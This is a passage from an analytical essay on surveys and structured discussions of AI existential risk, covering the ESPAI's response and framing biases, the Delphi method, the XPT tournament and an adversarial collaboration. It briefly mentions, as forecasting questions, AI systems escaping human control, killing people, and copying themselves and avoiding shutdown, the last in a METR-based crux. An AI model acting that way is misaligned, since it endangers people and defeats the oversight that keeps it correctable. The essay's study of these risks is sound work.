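There were only 15 general existential-risk experts, so the difference between them and the AI experts could easily be chance. The superforecasters' lower figure is harder to attribute to chance, although their interval slightly overlaps with the AI experts'. A survey of only superforecasters would have produced a risk estimate about an eighth as high as a survey of only AI experts.

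### Surveys of people who work on AI risk

People whose job is to reduce existential risk tend to give much higher estimates of the risk from AI than AI researchers in general do, but the surveys have asked the two groups different questions.

| Survey | Who answered | Chance of what? | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 1,321 authors of AI research | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
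| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | The future is drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research | 20% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | The same 44 people | The future is drastically less valuable because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 people attending a summit | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

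These medians can't be compared directly because the questions covered different outcomes and time periods. Under the 2021 questions, a future in which nobody dies would count if it fell far enough short of what was possible. One respondent complained that the wording could describe either the destruction of the world or a great future that might have been even better. Unlike the ESPAI question in the table, the 2026 question set a deadline of 2100, left out the word "severe", and didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that killed everyone would count. One person at the summit put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought the future might not be bad even then.

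Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent the 2021 survey to about 117 people at organisations that included OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. Answers differed greatly by employer. On the question about AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended, the median answer was 70% among MIRI's respondents and 26% among those from the other named organisations. If a few respondents had come from different organisations, the overall result could have been noticeably different.

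Another survey of people working on AI risk, run at about the same time as Bensinger's, drew 75 respondents, partly from the same organisations. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was only 10%, although the question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised the figure. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. That difference explains little of the gap, since Bensinger's median was 26% even without MIRI staff. The answer format may explain part of the rest, because the 75 respondents were given a list of probabilities with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%.

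Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a drastic loss from unsolved safety problems above 10%. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations who answered a similar question in 2021, 58% put it above 10%. Opinions may have changed in between, but Bensinger, who talked to these researchers regularly, had probably overestimated how many of them were that worried. This is a reason to survey even a small community whose members think they know one another's views.

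The 2026 figure comes from people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, whom the organisers described as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 respondents said 70% or more. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and that people who think powerful AI is far away rarely become leaders in AI safety. The organisers warned that the sample probably over-represented people who had already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated work.

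This makes it hard to say whose estimates are better. People who work on the problem may give high estimates because they know more, or they may have chosen the work because their estimates were already high. The same difficulty arises within the ESPAI, where the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell how much of this association comes from worried people choosing to think about the subject more.

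(Their paper also contains a more dramatic comparison, in which 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%. That can't be right if, as another table in the same appendix shows, the median answer of such respondents was 5%.)

Self-selection can matter even more when anyone may attend. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the ESPAI. Before the event, their median was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' figure. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the organisers asked the question two years later, changed the wording slightly, and offered ranges instead of letting people give any number.

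### How the ESPAI found its respondents

Critics of the ESPAI suspect a milder form of the same problem. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the 5% median would be higher than the median for the whole field. This is called non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't.

Grace's team took several steps to prevent selection bias. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, the team offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. They also announced the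 survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. About 1,600 of the addresses didn't work. Of the people at the remaining addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

A response rate of 15% is not unusual for a survey of this size, and a similar survey by University College London got 4%. The direction of any bias is uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers would probably expect powerful AI sooner, but they might think it more or less dangerous.

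In an FAQ published by AI Impacts, Grace first replies to the critics that only about one in twenty of those who began answering dropped out before the end, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Even if everyone who quit was among the least worried, the median would still be 5%. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction.

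Grace then looks at respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. At most, the subject had come up in conversation a few times. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because AI alarmed them, and their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents said they had thought about the subject a great deal. So an influx of committed safety researchers can't explain the headline figure.

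### What the reply leaves open

The reply addresses the problem of too many worried respondents better than the problem of too few sceptics. Leaving worried respondents out of the analysis doesn't add the views of researchers who, like Thomas Dietterich, disliked the questions and refused to take part. Respondents who had barely thought about AI risk may also differ from equally uninterested colleagues who deleted the email.

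Grace has a little evidence about refusals from the 2024 round, when the invitation included a link for people to say why they did not want to take part. Only 12 people did so, out of tens of thousands, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace suggests that motives like these might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the figure is that high and thinks the effect on the results would be small.

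A rough calculation shows that the median answer could depend on that share. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a chance of at least 5%. Suppose 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their views and would all have answered below 5%, while the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied. About 53% of all the researchers contacted would then have answered 5% or more, and the median would still be 5%. If one in six non-respondents stayed away because of their views, as in the 2024 sample, the share answering 5% or more would drop to just under 50% and the median would fall below 5%. That sample had only twelve people, which is far too few to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

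In the survey by Grace's team, about 1,560 published AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. That count would be the same even if every researcher who didn't respond would have said zero. It is enough to support Grace's point that some people in the field are worried, but not enough to establish what the typical researcher believes.

People who had barely considered the subject also gave a median of 5%. This suggests that the overall median doesn't depend on a worried minority, but it is a problem for anyone who wants an accurate forecast, because these respondents had put almost no relevant thought into their answers. If the survey's defenders rely on them to show that the sample is representative, they have a weaker case that the median reflects expert knowledge of the risk.

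### Checks on who took part

Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't, using public information about their careers and backgrounds. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

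These gaps would distort the median only if the groups held different views, and mostly they did not. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5% for extinction. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe, so hearing from more of them would probably have raised the overall estimate.

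Seniority, measured by citations, made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower among people who had spent longer in their field. It was 48% for those with 20 years or more, so their median estimate was below 5%, though not necessarily by much.

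All these comparisons assume that the respondents from each group are representative of it. If unconcerned researchers in both industry and academia didn't respond, the two groups of respondents would still agree, and both would be more worried than their colleagues. Grace suggests testing for this by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing how the answers change. If researchers who respond only for the larger sum gave much lower estimates, that would be direct evidence that the ordinary sample is more worried than the field as a whole.

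The results of the 2024 survey might have shown whether the pattern held. In October 2025, AI Impacts described them as "coming soon", but it does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. The most recent published ESPAI medians therefore come from answers researchers gave in October 2023.

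## How the wording of the question changes the answer

People can answer the same question differently depending on its wording or answer format, which is called a framing effect. The ESPAI tested for framing effects by giving different versions of some questions to random groups of respondents. These groups differ only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the framing is responsible.

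### Four questions about catastrophe

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or something comparable in four ways. Nearly everyone answered the question in the last row of this table. Each person also received one of the other three questions at random, and about half got the first-row question.

| What is the chance that... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
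| future AI advances cause this within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes this? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| the long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming machines come to outperform people at every task? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The question about losing control covers fewer possibilities than the general one in the first row. If someone used an obedient AI system to wipe out humanity, AI advances would have caused the extinction, but nobody would have lost control of the system. The answers about control should therefore be no higher than the general ones. They were higher, and chance alone would produce such a gap between the means less than one time in a hundred with groups of this size. The same thing happened in 2022, when the medians were also 5% and 10%. Perhaps the answers about control were higher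 because a specific cause is easier to imagine than "AI advances" in general.

The medians make this effect look bigger than it is. On the control question, 51.4% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, so the median would have fallen below 10% if two in every hundred respondents had answered below 10% instead. On the other two questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, that share was between 41% and 50%.

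Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference. The median stayed the same and the mean was 1.8 points lower, which could be due to chance. Respondents may think nearly all the risk falls within the next century, or they may not have paid much attention to the deadline.

The mean answer to the question about long-run impact was barely half the mean for the general question, although largely the same people answered both. For the long-run question, respondents had to assume that very capable machines will exist, which should have raised their answers. But they also had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Anyone who gave 50% to catastrophe had only 50% left for all the other outcomes, and this may have held down the highest answers.

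The choice of question also affects the apparent trend. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run impact fell from 14% to 9%, while their mean answer to the general question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. A journalist could report that AI researchers were becoming less afraid, or that little had changed, depending on which question they cited.

None of the four questions asked about extinction alone. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace lists this among the survey's main limitations. Her team added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because they wanted to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity's prospects, but as a result nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction. She thinks it may be a small part, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. Yet the headlines in January 2024, as Scientific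 American summarised them, were that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. (The Forecasting Research Institute later had to correct a similar slip in a report of its own, which had presented experts' forecasts of how a panel would vote in 2030 as plain probabilities.)

### All tasks and all occupations

The wording had a much larger effect on the dates for full automation. Some respondents estimated when every task could be automated, and others when every occupation could be. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

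An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do everything a surgeon does, from reading scans to reassuring patients, can do the surgeon's job. Once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the middle date for tasks is 2047, and the one for occupations is 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and more than 60 in the 2016 one, so it isn't peculiar to one group of respondents.

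Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the version about occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. The most common kind of job they named was in computing and mathematics, close to their own. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Respondents may also have assumed that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not, or have ignored the instruction about adoption.

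If respondents understood the two versions differently, both dates could be sensible answers. But the dates would still not help anyone who wants to use them, because nobody can tell how each respondent understood the question.

Changing only the answer format also shifts the forecast dates substantially. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the rest gave years for fixed probabilities. Someone with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast in either format. But in the 2023 survey, respondents given fixed years put a 50% chance of AI being able to do all tasks 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 ESPAI, reports this kind of effect on every forecasting question in that survey.

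Grace's team doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. That is reasonable, and the errors will partly cancel if one format makes people guess too early and the other too late. But if both make people guess too late, the combined date will be too late as well. Grace and colleagues say these wording effects suggest that even the pooled answer to a particular question is not an accurate guide.

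### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most extreme framing effect in this field comes from a survey of the public. Alongside the XPT, Ezra Karger's team at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts.

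The team then surveyed the same group again, this time showing them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1-in-X" for each risk. Their median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The AI figure was 600,000 times lower than the 2% they had given before.

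The experiment both showed respondents examples and had them answer in a new format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers disagreed about which change had mattered more. One suspected the examples of very low probabilities. Another blamed the format, arguing that people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections, so "0.1%" sounds low while "1 in a thousand" sounds high. They suggested testing the two explanations separately by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds.

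A follow-up by Karger's team suggests that the examples affect people's answers. Karger said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that when the team removed the lowest examples from the list and asked again, several people chose the lowest number still on it. He said they may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just have wanted to say that the risk is very low. If they meant only that, their number depends on the list they saw, and neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is really an estimate.

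Karger also described a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist. The journalist asked whether that meant zero, and by Karger's account she replied, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." In some other groups, 15% would be among the highest estimates.

If AI researchers use percentages in the same way, the ESPAI's 5% could be their way of saying "very unlikely". Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who wants to enter a whole number would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be confused attempts at tiny numbers. People who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable machines would presumably have come across other rare events, yet their estimates were similar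 to or somewhat higher than those of people who had thought little about the subject. Finally, Grace knew of only one study that had found the effect, and even if the effect is real, the lower answers may not be more reliable.

Her point about whole numbers is a good objection to the theory that people round their answers. It is a weaker objection to the idea that people start with a feeling, such as "unlikely but possible", and then pick a number that sounds right on a scale from 0 to 100, where 5% sounds low. Her argument from people who had thought a lot about the subject is stronger, but many of them may have taken it up because they were already worried.

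Percentages and "1 in X" odds can both cause errors. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1, so answers in percentages will probably be too high if the true risk is tiny. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the bigger number. It recommends giving the same figure in more than one format, and survey organisers could do this when asking for an estimate. For example, a respondent who types 5% could see "1 in 20" on the screen, next to the odds of some familiar events, and then confirm or change the answer.

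The most important question for expert surveys is whether experts' answers would also drop sharply. At the time of Karger's interview in September 2024, his team had not tried the method on experts or superforecasters, and Grace still knew of no second result in October 2025. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. A drop by a factor of only 1,000 would take the ESPAI's median from 5% to 1 in 20,000.

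Researchers can test which format is more accurate for events with known rates. Karger used deaths from bee and wasp stings as an example. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, first guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies this way. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez thought that deaths from stings were probably more common. A familiar example can therefore raise an estimate as well as lower it. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment to compare formats, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers about rare events. Researchers would still have to assume that the best method for bee stings is also the best for human extinction, which has never happened.

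### Asking researchers what worries them

All the questions so far ask for a probability or a date. The survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take it in June and July 2024, and sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

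This result is consistent with the ESPAI, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. Suppose every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance but worried more about misinformation, which is already here. The median in the ESPAI would be 5%, and nobody in the University College London survey would name existential risk. Conversely, someone who gave extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance could still worry about it most because so much is at stake.

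The ESPAI's results show that the same group can hold both views. Its organisers asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

An open question also measures what comes to mind first. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has asked the public a similar question, values the format because it shows people's spontaneous perceptions of risk. By that measure, existential risk is not what most AI researchers think of first. This matters for engagement, because researchers who give extinction a 5% chance when surveyed may hardly think about it the rest of the year.

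The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided its categories. It counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Merging all four would give at most 10.4%, since a single answer could fall into several categories. Far more answers, nearly 25%, fell into at least one of the four categories for harmful or careless use of AI.

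O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. The open question can't support such a broad claim, because naming one worry doesn't show how likely someone thinks the others are. The claim also fits poorly with their finding that 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey did not define, is inevitable. They also criticise the ESPAI for asking researchers to predict, which they say reveals little about the diversity or uncertainty of researchers' views. This criticism is only partly fair, because the ESPAI's report describes wide disagreement on almost every question. But they are right that respondents who are given only a box for a probability can't use it to object that the question is the wrong one to ask.

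Their team reports a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed answers from 4,260, or about 4% of the people invited. AI Impacts compares its own rate of 15% with 4% for this survey, but the 15% includes everyone who entered an answer, while the 4% includes only people whose answers the team analysed. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates were about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for this survey.

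### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the ESPAI, told Scientific American that its questions promote the idea of an existential threat and that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

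Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover this. That is a good reason to ask about existential risk, but the wording of the question could still distort the answers.

One part of the objection fails, because the assumption that such machines will exist can't be what produced the 5%. The three questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment did not include that assumption, and their medians were at least as high as the median for the question that did.

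Van Erven's complaint about missing mechanisms is harder to address by rewording the question. The control question named a mechanism in general terms and received higher estimates than the question that named none. A list of detailed scenarios might raise the estimates further by making catastrophe easier to picture, or lower them by showing how much would have to go wrong.

The broader charge is that a question about extinction puts the idea into people's heads. ESPAI respondents could answer 0%, and half of them considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. If the charge is right, that half should give lower estimates of an extremely bad outcome than the half asked about extinction first, or at least different ones. The organisers could check this with the answers they already have. The University College London survey supports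 Dietterich to some extent, since few researchers raised existential risk unprompted. But people often hold views they wouldn't volunteer, and surveyors have to ask about a subject to find out what people think.

### Which findings survive rewording

When AI researchers answer in percentages, their median for extinction or a comparable catastrophe is 5% or 10% on every wording Grace's team has tried. On each wording, more than a third of them give at least 10%. Most researchers were also optimistic overall in two surveys that asked about this very differently. In the ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people were more likely than bad ones. In the University College London survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

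About 70% of ESPAI respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Grace's team tested two definitions of such research, one of which added work on bias and fairness as an example, and found no significant difference in the answers. The definitions were otherwise identical, so this was a weak test of the effect of wording.

The forecast dates for full automation depend too much on wording to be reliable, but a survey that keeps its wording the same can still detect a change of opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the middle date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Even the 2023 respondents who were given fixed years, a wording that produced later dates, put the automation of all tasks 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the 2022 survey's combined forecast.

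The size of the risk is most in doubt, because nobody has asked experts to estimate it in a format that might produce a much lower answer. The experiment on the public gives some reason to trust comparisons between risks more than estimates of their size. When people answered in percentages, the median estimate for extinction from AI was two fifths of the median for extinction from any cause. In the "1 in X" format it was half, although both medians were lower by a factor of more than half a million. Such comparisons are enough for Michael Aird's argument that surveys are useful because they show outsiders which risks experts consider larger. But a government needs an estimate of the size of the risk from AI to weigh it against the cost of reducing it.

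## Whether experts correct one another when they discuss

A survey records experts' opinions without correcting them. If one respondent has misread a fact, the mistake affects the result unless another respondent's mistake cancels it out. A discussion might correct the mistake, but it might also spread it, for example if a famous professor speaks first and is wrong. Several methods try to let experts exchange arguments without the social pressure of a meeting.

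### The Delphi method

The best-known method for structured exchange between experts is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and their colleagues developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The organiser sends a questionnaire to a panel of experts, who answer it separately and anonymously. Everyone then gets a summary of the answers, usually the median and the range containing the middle half, often with the reasons people gave for unusual answers. The experts can then revise their answers, and the organiser may ask anyone still outside the middle half to explain why. After two or more rounds, when the answers have mostly stopped changing, the organiser reports the final median.

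Because the experts are anonymous, nobody has to agree with a superior or defend a position they took in public. The written summary also stops the most talkative person from dominating. But the experts cannot question one another directly.

In an experiment that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. At first the highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest, and by the end it was about twice the lowest. But nobody knew the right number, so the experiment showed only that the experts' estimates had moved closer together.

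Experts' estimates can converge without becoming more accurate. Suppose three experts give a risk of 1%, 5% and 30%, see that the median is 5%, and each move halfway towards it. Their estimates are now 3%, 5% and 17.5%, which looks much more like a consensus, but the median is still 5%. The median will improve only if experts move for a better reason than wanting to be near it, such as a good argument from the expert who said 30%.

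*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that tested the Delphi method on questions with known answers. Delphi panels were more accurate than a plain average of separate opinions in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary face-to-face groups, they were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. But many of the panels were students answering simple questions, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. An earlier review, Woudenberg's *An evaluation of Delphi* (1991), found no evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other methods, and attributed the consensus panels reached to pressure to conform. Rowe and Wright's count gives some reason to prefer a Delphi panel to a plain average, but only on questions whose answers could be checked.

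### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was a more ambitious attempt to improve opinions through discussion. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online summary, swaps the two numbers.)

Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Next, they joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts after comparing arguments. The organisers then merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to deal with each other's reasons. In the last stage, each team could also read another team's work before its members settled on their final forecasts.

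The institute offered prizes for accuracy, but in 2022 it could not check forecasts about 2100. It therefore also tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce forecasts that both groups could accept.

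They did not. The Forecasting Research Institute published the median forecasts for all causes, and a later report by its researchers restates those for AI:

| Chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "experts" in the two AI rows means only the AI experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

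The groups agreed much more closely on how the risks compare. According to readers who quoted the institute's announcement, the median estimate for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55% among experts on that subject and 0.074% among superforecasters. Both groups put the risk of extinction from AI at roughly five times the risk from nuclear war, although the experts' figures were seven or eight times higher than the superforecasters'. This supports Michael Aird's view that outsiders can learn how the risks rank from experts who disagree about their size. The comparison is loose, though, because the AI experts and the nuclear experts were different people.

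Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This suggests that participants disagreed partly about how easily humanity could die out from any cause, which discussing AI alone is unlikely to settle.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of good long-range judgement, and until it knows, the finding is a weak reason to trust the lower estimates. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between beliefs about existential risk and accuracy on the short-run questions that have since resolved, so those scores do not favour either side.

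Comments from several participants on the announcement suggest that there was less discussion than the design called for. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, but teammates' comments often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this participant had forgotten the details. The team had a dozen members, most of them anonymous. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls and doubted that comment threads suited such complicated topics. According to a third commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The failure to converge was therefore weak evidence about what more thorough discussion could achieve.

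### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and much closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must represent each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

Eleven participants were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To find this group, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant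 for 31. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and tried to summarise that person's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with outside experts on AI risk.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

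Even the five-point drop may have had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4. Only one of the six mentioned learning something that sounds like a sceptic's point, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared. There was no comparison group that skipped the discussions, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the news.

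Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written for itself. For example, both sides knew that the sceptics thought many separate things would have to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. They also knew that the concerned group thought nobody has a reliable way to control AI systems much more capable than people. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in one place and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" seems right, since Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

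### The search for questions that would change minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change what they believed about the risk. Most had to resolve by 2030, so that people could learn from them in time. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and closer to an hour on each of four questions.

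Participants estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give to an existential catastrophe if the event occurred. A useful crux needs to be reasonably likely as well as informative. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

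The most promising question for bringing the two sides together was about METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By the end of 2030, will METR or a similar group conclude that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory? Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

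| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds puts it at 22.2%, so the gap they should expect after the answer is known is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

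which is about one point less than the gap they started with. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.) The narrowing would come from the more likely case in which METR finds nothing and Yael worries less. If METR does find these abilities, this pair will be further apart than before.

The result is small partly because people with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. If they did, they should have moved already. By Yael's figures, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as before. By Blake's, it falls to 20.9 points, but only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does.

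A very low estimate also limits how much someone can expect to change their mind. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't think they are more than 10% likely to later put it at 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So even perfectly open-minded sceptics would have found few questions whose answers they expected to change their forecasts much. Their forecasts might still change a lot if they turned out to be wrong about METR, because the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%. The project's questions also didn't cover what people would believe if several surprising things happened together.

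People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question about two deadly incidents, the median chance they gave of catastrophe if the incidents happened was 37%. On the version they considered for an hour, it was 17%, lower than the chance they had given without any incidents. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts within weeks because of attention from policymakers.

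For both the concerned group and the sceptics, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence. If so, an expert's opinion is useful evidence mainly to people who already trust that expert's reasoning, which is a problem for surveys meant to inform both sides.

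### Why they did not converge

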